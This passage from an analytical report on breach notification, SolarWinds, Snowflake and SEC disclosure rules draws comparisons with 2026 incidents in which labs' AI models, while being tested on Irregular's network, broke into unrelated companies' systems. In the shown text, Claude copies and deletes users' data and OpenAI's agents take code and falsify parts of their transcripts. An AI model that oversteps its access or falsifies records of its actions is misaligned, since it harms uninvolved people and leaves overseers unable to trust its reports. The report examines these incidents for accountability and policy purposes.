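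Blackbaud paid $59.25 million in settlements: $3 million to the SEC in 2023, $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia later that year, and $6.75 million to California in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed no fine but ordered Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needed. The commission also objected to Blackbaud's inaccurate notice. That objection matters for AI incidents because the victims of the 2026 breaches depended on the labs much as the charities had depended on Blackbaud. If a lab writes that its model retrieved nothing, a small company with poor logs may have no way to check before it reassures its own customers.

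### Does notification help?

The best-known evidence comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011). American states adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

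Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft. A notice may lead people to check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed, which would make a law look less effective than it is. National companies sometimes notify everyone once a single state requires it, which would also hide some of the benefit. But many states made it easier to freeze a credit file in the same years, which may explain some of the fall in complaints. Few victims know where the thief got their details, so the link to breaches is uncertain.

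*More Than a Suspect* (Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, 2020) used American data from 2005 to 2017 and a different statistical method, and also found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. So the effect is probably real but small.

One reason may be how people respond. Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan (2018), in *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, studied the 2012 theft of taxpayers' records from South Carolina's revenue department. Some people whose records were exposed froze their credit files or began monitoring them, while people who had only seen the news hardly reacted. This is a good argument for telling people directly, which a lab's blog post about an unnamed victim cannot do. But many direct notices also fail. Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, surveyed 413 people and showed those affected which breaches had exposed their email addresses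 and other details. These participants had not known about 74 per cent of the breaches.

Legislators also hope that embarrassment will make companies improve their security. The studies of identity theft cannot separate this effect from the effect of people protecting themselves, and the difference matters for AI-caused breaches. A lab is unlikely to use a stranger's bank details for fraud, so the people whose data was exposed may have less to protect themselves against. The embarrassment would fall on the victim company, because it signed the notice.

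### When the intruder is a lab

Breach notification laws impose duties on the holder of the data and almost none on the intruder. That was sensible when intruders were criminals, who would not report themselves anyway. But as a result, these laws did not require any of the four labs to notify the companies whose systems their models had entered, even after the labs had found the evidence.

Suppose the invented shop from the start of this report is in the EU. The lab's model has copied 300 customers' addresses, but the shop hasn't noticed. It is not yet aware of a breach, so it has nothing to report. After waiting three months, the lab sends the shop the relevant part of the transcript. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which an outsider shows a controller clear evidence of a disclosure, and concludes that the controller is then aware beyond doubt. The shop now has 72 hours to notify its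 regulator, unless it decides that a risk is unlikely. If it has to notify and doesn't, it faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The lab faces no penalty under the same articles for its delay.

The shop's duties also depend on how specific the lab's message is. A vague warning that a model "may have interacted with" the shop's website would entitle the shop to investigate before the 72 hours began, and it might find nothing if the shop's logs were poor. A public post that doesn't identify the shop would not affect its duties.

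A victim's failure to notice a breach isn't a complete excuse. The GDPR requires controllers to have measures for detecting breaches, and under the US health rule a hospital can violate its notification deadline if reasonable diligence would have revealed the intrusion. But enforcement is slow and usually begins after someone else discovers the breach. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes the case of Perry Johnson, a medical transcription vendor whose software recorded an intruder's movements for two months without alerting its security team. The company allegedly learned of the breach from the hackers. It agreed to pay $300,000 over the breach, which exposed more than 13 million people's data, and will owe another $9.7 million if it fails to improve its security.

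Lowenstein suggests that companies check whether their contracts with AI providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that reach their systems. A company that already uses a lab's products could ask for this requirement. But the namesake company had no reason to have a contract with Anthropic or Irregular, and neither would most other third parties whose systems a stray model might reach.

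Whether the people whose data was taken would be notified depends heavily on the country. The email addresses and chat histories that Claude took in the namesake breach are all personal data under the GDPR. California's definition is much narrower. It covers a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a bank login or medical information, and an email address only when combined with a password or security answer that opens an account. The email addresses alone would not count, but a chat in which a named user described an illness might, so the company would have to read its users' conversations to find out whether it had a duty to notify them. The shop's 300 postal addresses would not require a notice in California even if the shop knew exactly what had happened.

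### The copy in the lab's transcripts

California's law depends on whether an unauthorised person "acquired" the information. A human intruder can look at a customer list without taking a copy, but when an AI model displays the list, the list becomes part of the transcript, and a lab that stores the transcript then has the data. The lab, unlike the model, is a person in law, so it may have acquired the records even if the model only viewed them.

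The lab may then take on duties of its own. Under the GDPR, storing personal data is a form of processing, and whoever decides why and how to process the data is a controller. The lab could argue that it never decided to collect these people's data and for months did not know it had done so, but that argument becomes much weaker once the lab finds the data and chooses to keep the transcript, even for a good reason such as an investigation. Whether the GDPR applies to an American lab's test records at all depends mostly on how closely the testing is connected to the lab's business in Europe.

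If the GDPR does apply, Article 14 imposes a duty separate from the breach rules. A controller that obtained personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must inform that person, normally within a month. A lab with only a list of usernames might rely on the exception for cases where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That would be harder to argue if the lab had working email addresses, as in the namesake breach. The lab would also need a lawful reason to keep the data and would have to consider requests to delete it.

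Articles 33 and 34 fit less well because the breach of security happened at the victim and the lab's copy has not leaked. If someone later broke into the lab's transcript store, the lab would probably have to report that second breach as controller. If Irregular, the evaluation vendor, held the transcripts for the lab, it would have to notify the lab first, and the lab would then probably have to report the breach. This two-step duty would apply only to the second breach.

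California's wording allows a bolder argument that the lab must notify the victim. A business that "maintains" personal information it doesn't own must notify the owner immediately if an unauthorised person has acquired it. A lab with someone else's customer records in its transcripts arguably maintains them, and the unauthorised person was the lab itself. But the law defines a breach as one affecting information "maintained by the individual or business", and the victim was maintaining the records when the model took them. The provision also seems to be meant for vendors with a customer to notify. A court could reasonably reject the argument, and it would work only for the narrow kinds of data California covers. The US health rule supports this argument even less, because breaking into a hospital does not make a lab the hospital's business associate.

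The transcript may be the only full record of what the model did, so deleting it immediately to protect people's privacy could destroy evidence. A lab could instead restrict access to the original, give the victim a copy, and remove personal details from the versions that other investigators use. The GDPR allows a controller to keep data it needs for legal claims, even if someone asks for that data to be deleted.

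### When nobody's personal data is involved

Data breach notification laws generally don't require anyone to report an intrusion, however serious, if no personal data was involved. A model could take over a company's servers and copy its product designs without anyone having to give notice under these laws, although contracts, cybersecurity rules for particular industries and the newer AI laws might require it.

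The GDPR covers unauthorised access, alteration and loss as well as copying, so deleting one user's account, as Claude did in the namesake breach, can be a personal data breach even if the intruder keeps nothing. California's law covers only acquisition. Code repositories, such as the ones OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face, usually contain their developers' names and email addresses. These are personal data under the GDPR, but a regulator would probably see little risk to the developers. In assessing that risk, the regulator would not consider the code's value to a competitor or to the next attacker.

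## What did SolarWinds show about a supplier breach that each customer sees only in part?

In December 2020 the security company FireEye found hidden code in an update to Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, had sent out the update itself. Two customers had already told SolarWinds that Orion was making connections it shouldn't, one in the spring and one in October. Some SolarWinds staff had noticed that the two reports were similar.

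The intruders were mostly spying, so breach notification law had little effect on how the case unfolded. The case is useful here because SolarWinds, like Irregular in 2026, was the one company that could compare what was happening to its different customers.

### How one update reached 18,000 customers

The fullest account of what SolarWinds' staff knew is the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), from the regulator's lawsuit against the company. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) reported, most of the case failed early, and no trial has tested the allegations. But the complaint quotes many internal messages written at the time.

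According to the SEC, the intruders first got into SolarWinds' network in January 2019 with stolen login details and a device the company did not manage. An engineer had pointed out that weakness six months earlier. In the autumn the intruders added harmless code to Orion as a test, and nobody noticed. From February 2020 they inserted a *backdoor*, a hidden way in. Their tool altered Orion while SolarWinds' systems were assembling the finished program, so developers who reread their source code would have found nothing wrong.

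Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that after a customer's Orion server installed the update, the backdoor looked up an internet address. The lookup carried information identifying the organisation. The intruders then chose the organisations that interested them and sent them a second program that let the intruders go further into the network.

For most customers, the attack never reached that last step. Krebs on Security (2020) reported SolarWinds' statement in December 2020 that about 33,000 of its customers used Orion and fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. SolarWinds explained in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the 18,000 figure came from download records, and estimated that the intruders had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers. In February 2021 the White House counted about 100 companies and nine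 federal agencies. On either count, under 1 per cent of the customers with the backdoor suffered a deeper intrusion, but each of the others had to search its own records to rule one out.

### What the early witnesses knew

The first known warning came from the US Justice Department, where an office was trying out Orion before buying it. In late May 2020 it noticed unusual traffic from the trial server, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The SEC called this customer "U.S. Government Agency A", but left "DOJ" in testimony from Timothy Brown, SolarWinds' head of security.

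SolarWinds found that one component of Orion was trying to send details of the department's network to an outside website, but it could not work out why, even with help from the department and two security companies. One of those companies was Mandiant, according to WIRED. Mandiant was then part of FireEye, so FireEye had already examined part of the case in the spring, before solving it in December.

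The investigators suspected that someone had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, according to the passages of WIRED's article that ReversingLabs reproduces. The department also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of US civilian networks. In August the department bought Orion. Schneier writes that it "ignored" what it had found, which seems harsh, since it had called in investigators and told both the supplier and CISA. The investigators were looking for a flaw that an intruder had used, but the intruder's code had arrived inside the product.

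Volexity, another security company, traced a break-in at an American think tank to an Orion server that summer. It suspected a backdoor but did not find one.

Palo Alto Networks came next, when its Orion server contacted the intruders' address on 29 September and downloaded a second program on 5 October. Security software blocked the program. Staff isolated the server, told SolarWinds and correctly concluded that the attack had failed, which made it easy to close the case. In December, the chief executive wrote in *Palo Alto Networks Rapid Response* (Arora, 2020) that the company had thought the incident was isolated. He didn't mention that it had warned SolarWinds, a detail Unit 42 added later.

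If the SEC is right, Palo Alto asked SolarWinds a question whose honest answer would have shown that the incident was not isolated. The SEC's "Cybersecurity Firm B" is almost certainly Palo Alto, because the dates and events match closely. On a 5 November call, the firm asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave this way. A SolarWinds employee said it hadn't, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." A manager had told him not to disclose the earlier attack. SolarWinds' staff suggested that the customer had failed to install an old patch. The customer replied in writing that the cause looked like an unknown vulnerability.

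### Why the two reports met and nothing happened

SolarWinds employees did connect the two customers' reports. In June an employee worried in a chat that "there are other cases like this but unnoticed". In July Brown wrote that the intruder was either already inside the customer's network or studying Orion for use in larger attacks. In November several people in a group chat remarked that the two customers' reports were similar. The second report made it much more likely that the intruder was studying Orion for larger attacks.

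SolarWinds scored incidents from 0 to 3. Any incident that affected several customers should have scored at least 2, which meant telling the chief executive. Staff scored both reports 0 because they treated each as affecting one customer. Counting one campaign as two incidents with a single victim each made the problem look smaller. Irregular would later make a problem look smaller by counting several victims as one incident.

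Attackers had also used a different SolarWinds product to attack at least nine firms that managed computers for other businesses, and SolarWinds recorded on an internal form in September that security issues were arriving faster than engineers could fix them. These problems may explain why the investigation was poor, but they don't explain the false answer on the call.

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (SUNBURST is the usual name for the backdoor) disclosed the two customer reports. It said that the incidents might be related "with the benefit of hindsight" and that the company had not identified the malicious code at the time. It is true that the company had not identified the code, but messages the SEC cited show that staff had connected the two reports to each other before FireEye supplied the code on 12 December 2020. Brown testified that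 he then needed no further analysis to match it to both earlier cases.

The discovery let other companies search too. Palo Alto sells a service that records which internet addresses its customers' machines look up. When it searched those records for the backdoor's address, it found requests from every month between April and November. It had held traces of the campaign for most of the year but had no reason to look for them. Anthropic similarly held transcripts of its models' breaches but had no reason to search them until OpenAI's announcement.

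The Justice Department's public account was also narrower than it sounded. In January 2021 the department said it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on 24 December, according to Fortune's *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021). That may well be accurate for the statement's subject, the intrusion into about 3 per cent of the department's email accounts. But few readers would have guessed from it that the department had reported a suspicious Orion server seven months earlier.

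### Russia's responsibility and SolarWinds'

On 5 January 2021 four US agencies said the intruder was probably Russian, and in April the US government named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Fortune's *SolarWinds hackers access high level Homeland Security emails* (2021) noted that Russia had denied any role. SolarWinds said in January that its investigations had not verified the intruders' identity.

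This technical attribution left open who should have prevented the breach. SolarWinds called the attack one of the most complex in history. The SEC replied, in effect, that an attacker's sophistication does not excuse a weakness the company had known about for months and could have fixed with simple measures. Both could be right, because the tool that altered Orion was ingenious, but the attackers first got in with a stolen password.

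A better defence is that Russian intelligence would have found another route. There is some evidence for this, as CISA reported intrusions that looked like the work of the same group at organisations where it had found no affected copy of Orion. Better security at SolarWinds probably wouldn't have kept the spies out of every victim's network, but it might have denied them this route into 18,000 networks. A successful investigation in June would also have given customers six more months to respond.

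Customers also had some control over how far the breach went. In June 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told Senator Ron Wyden that some organisations had blocked their Orion servers from making outgoing internet connections, and that the intruders had got no further into those organisations' networks. He cautioned that some agencies couldn't operate that way. Irregular's test machines in 2026 didn't have outgoing connections blocked, though they needed internet access much less.

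### A duty to report, six years later

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the government's response in *Cybersecurity* (2022). Officials told the auditors that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. Agencies had also kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Legal restrictions caused some of the delay, as the title of SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* indicates. But officials found that working directly with companies had made the response more efficient.

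Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the law moved from voluntary to mandatory reporting because of concerns after SolarWinds and the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline. Organisations in sectors such as energy and health care will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

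None of this is in force yet. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. That version was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now only federal civilian agencies have to report. The final text is not public, and in October the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal.

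The case for compulsion rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that three organisations each notice something odd, and that each independently tells the same agency with probability $r$. The agency needs at least two reports to see a pattern, and the chance that it gets them is

$$P = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3 = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

If 30 per cent of organisations report voluntarily, the agency has a 22 per cent chance of getting the two or more reports it needs to see a pattern. If a law raises the share to 90 per cent, that chance rises to 97 per cent.

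That calculation assumes the reporting duty would have covered what the organisations noticed in 2020, and it might not have. Palo Alto believed it had stopped an isolated attack, so it would have had little reason to think the incident was serious enough to report. The Justice Department had already told CISA, so CIRCIA might not have produced any further reports. A rule requiring a supplier to report when a second customer describes the same strange behaviour would have suited this case better, and it would have applied to SolarWinds.

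SolarWinds' staff managed to connect their reports without a standard vocabulary, but CISA's new reporting form, introduced on 9 November, may help a little. In it, CISA asks for observed activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can connect reports that would otherwise look separate.

### Snowflake and the missing second login step

Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts, copied the data and demanded money. Google's Mandiant reported in June that it and Snowflake had notified roughly 165 organisations that their data might have been exposed. Victims included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and AT&T, where the criminals copied call and text records for nearly all mobile customers.

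Snowflake said it had found no evidence that its platform was flawed or had been breached, and that the criminals had targeted customers who relied on a password alone. Mandiant's findings supported this. Every case it had handled began with a customer's stolen credentials, some of which malware had captured as early as 2020.

The customers could have turned on a second login step, changed old passwords or accepted logins only from known addresses. Malware stole some of the passwords from laptops that contractors controlled, several of which were also used for games and pirated software. Snowflake controlled the defaults, which allowed logins with only a password, and until July 2024 it gave customers' administrators no simple way to require the second step for every user. It later made the step standard for new accounts and announced that it would phase out password-only logins.

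Snowflake's statement was true but omitted the company's own choices. Each customer could have protected itself by changing one setting, but a stricter default would have protected them all. The lack of that default doesn't excuse a large customer for leaving a password unchanged for three years, particularly when the people whose records it held couldn't change any setting.

Mandiant also connected the Snowflake thefts much faster than anyone had connected the SolarWinds breaches. In April it learned of stolen records that turned out to come from one customer's Snowflake account. It recognised a wider campaign in May and told Snowflake on 22 May. As an investigator, Mandiant could compare victims, and it had no product to defend. The thieves were also easier to spot than the Russian spies behind SolarWinds, because they advertised what they had stolen.

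### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Irregular passed the warning on far better than SolarWinds had, telling the other labs within days of hearing from Anthropic. But Irregular had not noticed any of the breaches itself, whereas SolarWinds' staff had noticed that the two reports they received were similar.

| | SolarWinds, 2020 | Snowflake, 2024 | Irregular, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who broke in | Russian intelligence | Criminals | The customers' own AI models |
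| What the supplier controlled | The security of its product | Login defaults | The test network's internet connection |
| What the customers controlled | Their servers' outgoing connections | Passwords and the second login step | Their models, and in Anthropic's case the prompts |
| Known scale | About 100 organisations entered, of up to 18,000 with the backdoor | About 165 exposed | Four labs; between four and nine victims |
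| Who was harmed | Customers | Customers and the people in their data | Strangers |
| Who first connected the cases | SolarWinds' staff, privately; FireEye supplied the proof | Mandiant | Anthropic for its own; Irregular across the labs |

The biggest practical difference from SolarWinds is that nobody was trying to hide the 2026 breaches from Irregular. The spies who breached SolarWinds disguised their traffic as Orion's own. They removed the backdoor from the company's systems in June 2020, the same month that SolarWinds received the Justice Department's report. According to the SEC, they were copying email from the company's security staff, so they may have known about the report, though nobody has shown that they did. In the 2026 breaches, a simple test from inside the network would have found the open internet connection. Irregular and the labs therefore have a weaker excuse than SolarWinds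 for missing the cause. Detecting what a model does once it is out can be harder. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified parts of their transcripts.

A vendor with few customers can warn them faster. Brown recalled in ISACA's *Post Breach Lessons Learned from SolarWinds CISO Tim Brown* that when SolarWinds needed to warn thousands of organisations, it had their sales contacts but not their security contacts. Irregular could have phoned every affected lab in an afternoon. But a small client list makes confidentiality harder to keep. SolarWinds could have told Palo Alto that "another customer" had seen the same thing while revealing almost nothing. If a vendor with four clients says that, the listener knows it is one of three competitors.

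The victims here are also much less able to identify the vendor. The Justice Department knew to call SolarWinds because the odd traffic came from a server running Orion. The company that Claude attacked because of its name had no such clue pointing to Irregular, so a vendor in Irregular's position can't expect the kind of complaint that SolarWinds received twice.

Customers of a software supplier also want the truth from it, because they are at risk. Palo Alto pressed SolarWinds and rejected its explanation. The labs had less reason to press Irregular, because their own models had done the damage and a full count of the victims would embarrass the labs as well as Irregular. The victims had the strongest reason to press Irregular, but most had probably never heard of it.

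## Can SEC disclosure rules stop a company from telling half the story?

US securities law serves investors, whereas breach notification laws serve the people whose data an intruder took. Under securities law, a company that speaks about something investors care about may not mislead them by leaving out facts. The SEC and private investors have used this principle against companies that played down a hack. It is much harder to use when the company caused the hack and an unrelated party suffered it, as happened in 2026.

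### What a company must report, and when

Public companies in the United States use Form 8-K to report important events without waiting for the next quarterly report. In July 2023 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to add Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). An incident is material if a reasonable investor is substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares.

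The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. If a company discovers a breach on Tuesday 1 September 2026 and decides on Friday 18 September that the breach is material, the filing is due on Thursday 24 September, 23 days after the discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the board committee meeting that would decide the question, or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time.

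The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact, or reasonably likely material impact, on the company. If it doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. An earlier draft of the rule would also have required companies to report whether the incident was ongoing, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether they had fixed the problem. The SEC dropped those items after companies objected that the details would help attackers. Neither version expressly required companies to say how the intruder got in or who could have prevented the breach.

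A company can delay its filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days and be extended by another 30, then by another 60 in extraordinary national security cases. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

SEC disclosure rules don't exempt incidents on a supplier's systems. The SEC reasoned that investors would still consider a serious theft of a company's data important if the data was on somebody else's computer. Depending on the facts, the supplier, the customer, both or neither may have to file. But a customer can rely on the information it has, and generally doesn't have to question the supplier beyond their normal contacts. A supplier's incomplete account can therefore end up in a customer's filing, much as Blackbaud's wrong assurance ended up in its charity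 customers' letters.

The Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to postpone disclosing that criminals had copied its call records from its Snowflake account in April 2024. AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the theft, and wrote that the records had been on "a third-party cloud platform". A spokesperson named Snowflake to journalists, but an investor who read only the filing would not have learned which supplier was involved.

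### The campaign to abolish the rule

In a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, five banking and securities groups asked the SEC to withdraw the requirement. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, they argue that confidential reports to regulators already give the government what it needs, and that a public filing tells attackers which companies are in trouble. A filing can also strengthen a criminal's position in ransom talks, because the company has just announced that the damage is serious. One ransomware gang reported its victim to the SEC to pressure the company.

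Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, replied that companies don't have to publish the vulnerability or the method of attack, so calling a filing a roadmap for hackers "is a stretch". He seems right about the technical details, though that doesn't answer the point about ransom talks. A filing that omits how the intruder got in is fairly safe to publish, but it can't show whether the company, its supplier or somebody else left the way open, which is the rule's main weakness as a means of establishing responsibility.

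No change to Item 1.05 had been reported by early December 2026. The SEC's 2026 agenda included a general proposal to "rationalize" disclosure, projected for October, but no item listed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) mentions cyber incidents. In November the SEC proposed changes to the disclosure of executives' pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that such a proposal leaves existing requirements in place until the SEC adopts a final rule. Abolition is still a real possibility, since Hester Peirce, who voted against Item 1.05 in 2023, now belongs to the commission's Republican majority.

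### How much do the filings reveal?

At first, companies filed quickly and said little about the consequences. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) counted 11 companies that had used Item 1.05 by late March 2024, and found that they were filing faster than they could analyse the financial effects. Some reported incidents they hadn't decided were material. In May 2024 an SEC official discouraged using Item 1.05 for such incidents and pointed companies to Item 8.01, a voluntary part of the same form. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) found a clear move to Item 8.01 afterwards.

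Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported incidents since April 2024, 26 under the voluntary item and 15 under the mandatory Item 1.05. American Banker, using a Debevoise tracker that covers the two years after the May statement, reported 50 voluntary filers and 29 mandatory ones. In both counts, about 63 per cent of the companies chose the voluntary item, in effect telling investors that they hadn't determined that the incident was material.

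Greenberg Traurig also found that recent filings, especially those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about the affected systems and the stolen data. The extra detail describes the damage more than its causes.

Mandatory filings are also rare. The SEC estimated in 2023 that about 7,300 operating companies filed on its domestic forms. Twenty-nine of them made mandatory filings in two years, or about one in 250. The filings don't show whether very few companies had serious incidents or many had incidents they judged immaterial.

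### One private supplier, six public customers

CDK Global sells software that about 15,000 car dealerships in North America use to handle sales, loans and repairs. Criminals attacked the company on 19 June 2024, and it shut down most of its systems. CDK had been privately owned since 2022 and had no duty to file a Form 8-K. But several of the largest dealership groups were public, and within about a week Asbury, AutoNation, Group 1, Lithia, Penske and Sonic had used that form to tell investors about the attack.

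The same attack affected these companies very differently. AutoNation later estimated that the attack cost it about $1.50 a share in one quarter. Penske said it used the affected system mainly in its truck dealerships, which sell fewer vehicles and serve business customers. The SEC had anticipated such differences in 2023, when it wrote that an incident affecting several companies may be reportable for some of them and not for others.

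An investor who read the filings together could see that six dealer groups had the same problem and that CDK was the source. The dealers described their own disruption but couldn't see how the criminals had entered CDK's systems or whether CDK had ignored a warning, so more dealer filings wouldn't have revealed either.

CDK was a private company, but the incident still entered the public record because it hurt publicly traded customers. The labs that used Irregular's test network in 2026 were also its customers, but they had little loss of their own to report because their business carried on as normal while their models broke into other people's systems.

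### When silence is lawful and half the truth is not

A company generally has no duty to tell investors everything important it knows. It must disclose what a specific rule such as Item 1.05 requires, and whatever is needed to keep its other statements from misleading people. The second duty comes mainly from the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false statements and the omission of material facts needed to make a company's statements "not misleading".

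In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) the Supreme Court used an old property case to explain half-truths. A seller tells a buyer that the city may build two new roads near the land, but doesn't mention a third that might cut the land in two. The seller has said nothing false, but the buyer will reasonably assume that the seller has mentioned all the important roads.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored fuel oil, hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in that kind of fuel. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if another SEC rule required the disclosure. They have to identify something the company said that the omission made misleading.

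Item 1.05 has a similar gap. The SEC can penalise a company for failing to file, but the rule includes a limited protection against fraud claims based only on that failure. A company that files a misleading account doesn't get this protection. The protection is fair because it can be hard to decide whether an incident is material, and the company has to decide fairly quickly. But a cautious lawyer may recommend saying as little as possible, so a doctrine that makes companies' statements more complete can also lead them to publish fewer.

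The SEC reminded companies in 2023 that they can also have a duty to correct a statement they later discover was untrue or misleading when they made it. In some circumstances they have a duty to update a statement that has become inaccurate, for example if investors are still relying on it.

### Four SolarWinds customers that said too little

On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four companies whose systems the suspected SolarWinds hackers had entered. Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures* lists the penalties, which totaled just under $7 million. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

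| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC found it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyber intrusions as something that might happen | Two related intrusions had happened, and the hackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | The hackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
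| Check Point | $995,000 | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | Hackers had been inside its own network |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Disclosed the attack, including the theft of some source code and access to encrypted credentials | What kind of code they had taken, and how many customers' credentials they had accessed |

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* divides the cases into two types. Unisys and Check Point kept using general or hypothetical warnings after they knew of real intrusions. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed incidents but left out details that the SEC considered material. All the fraud charges rested on negligence, so the SEC didn't have to show that anyone had meant to deceive. The SEC also penalized Unisys for lacking proper procedures to get information about incidents to the people who wrote its disclosures, and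 Unisys's penalty was the largest of the four.

Two of the five commissioners, Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they accused the SEC of making rules through enforcement, relying on immaterial details that the companies had left out, and judging the companies with hindsight. They also warned that companies would respond by filling their disclosures with trivia, making the important facts harder to find.

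The objection is strongest for Mimecast, which had already said that hackers had taken source code. It isn't obvious that knowing which parts of the product the code came from would have changed an investor's decision. The objection is much weaker for Unisys, because saying that a breach could happen means something quite different from saying that it has happened twice. Avaya is a closer call. A reader who is told about a limited number of emails will probably assume that the hackers got nothing else of importance, so the 145 files do change the meaning of the sentence. The settlement didn't test whether they would also have changed the value of Avaya's shares.

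Anthropic's mild July description of the namesake breach resembles Avaya's. It omitted details that mattered a good deal to the website's users, but the test under securities law would be whether they mattered to someone buying Anthropic shares.

### The case against SolarWinds itself

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of overstating the company's security before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024.

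The part most relevant to half-truths concerned the Form 8-K that SolarWinds filed on 14 December 2020, which said the hidden code could potentially allow an attacker to compromise customers' servers. The SEC objected to "could" because the company already knew of customers whose Orion servers had behaved suspiciously, and Brown had connected the new code to their reports. Engelmayer found that the filing was not misleading when read as a whole. SolarWinds had only just learned of the code, and it had disclosed that up to 18,000 customers might be affected. Its share price had fallen sharply on the news, and in his view the market had understood how serious this was.

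That may well be the right result for investors, because their potential losses depended much more on the 18,000 customers than on who had missed a clue in June. But the earlier reports were the best evidence that SolarWinds could have caught the campaign sooner, and the company could lawfully leave them out of its first filing.

Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's claim about the company's reporting procedures. SolarWinds had a system for reporting serious incidents to its executives, but its staff had scored two incidents too low. He held that such mistakes don't by themselves show that the system was deficient. He also dismissed a claim that the law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity in general.

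One group of fraud claims survived, those about the "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had published on its website since 2017. The statement described strong password rules and limits on who could use the company's systems, and the SEC alleged that internal messages showed these descriptions were false. Engelmayer held that the statement could mislead investors even though SolarWinds had written it for customers, because anyone could read it. So a public company can face a securities fraud claim over a web page, a blog post or an answer on a customer questionnaire, even if it never repeats the statement in a filing.

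The SEC dropped the case before trial, on 20 November 2025. It did so with prejudice, which means it can't bring the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The SEC said it was using its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Because there was no trial, nobody has established whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Engelmayer's reasoning may persuade other judges, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind them.

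Engelmayer's ruling and the four settlements also don't amount to a consistent rule on hypothetical warnings. The SEC penalised Unisys for such warnings three months after Engelmayer had found SolarWinds' adequate. The facts differed, since Unisys knew that hackers had taken its data, while SolarWinds' staff had not yet worked out what the two customers' reports meant. A company that knows it has been breached has a weaker defence than one that has misread the evidence. This gives companies some reason not to investigate too closely, though choosing not to look carries other risks.

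### Which companies did these rules cover in 2026?

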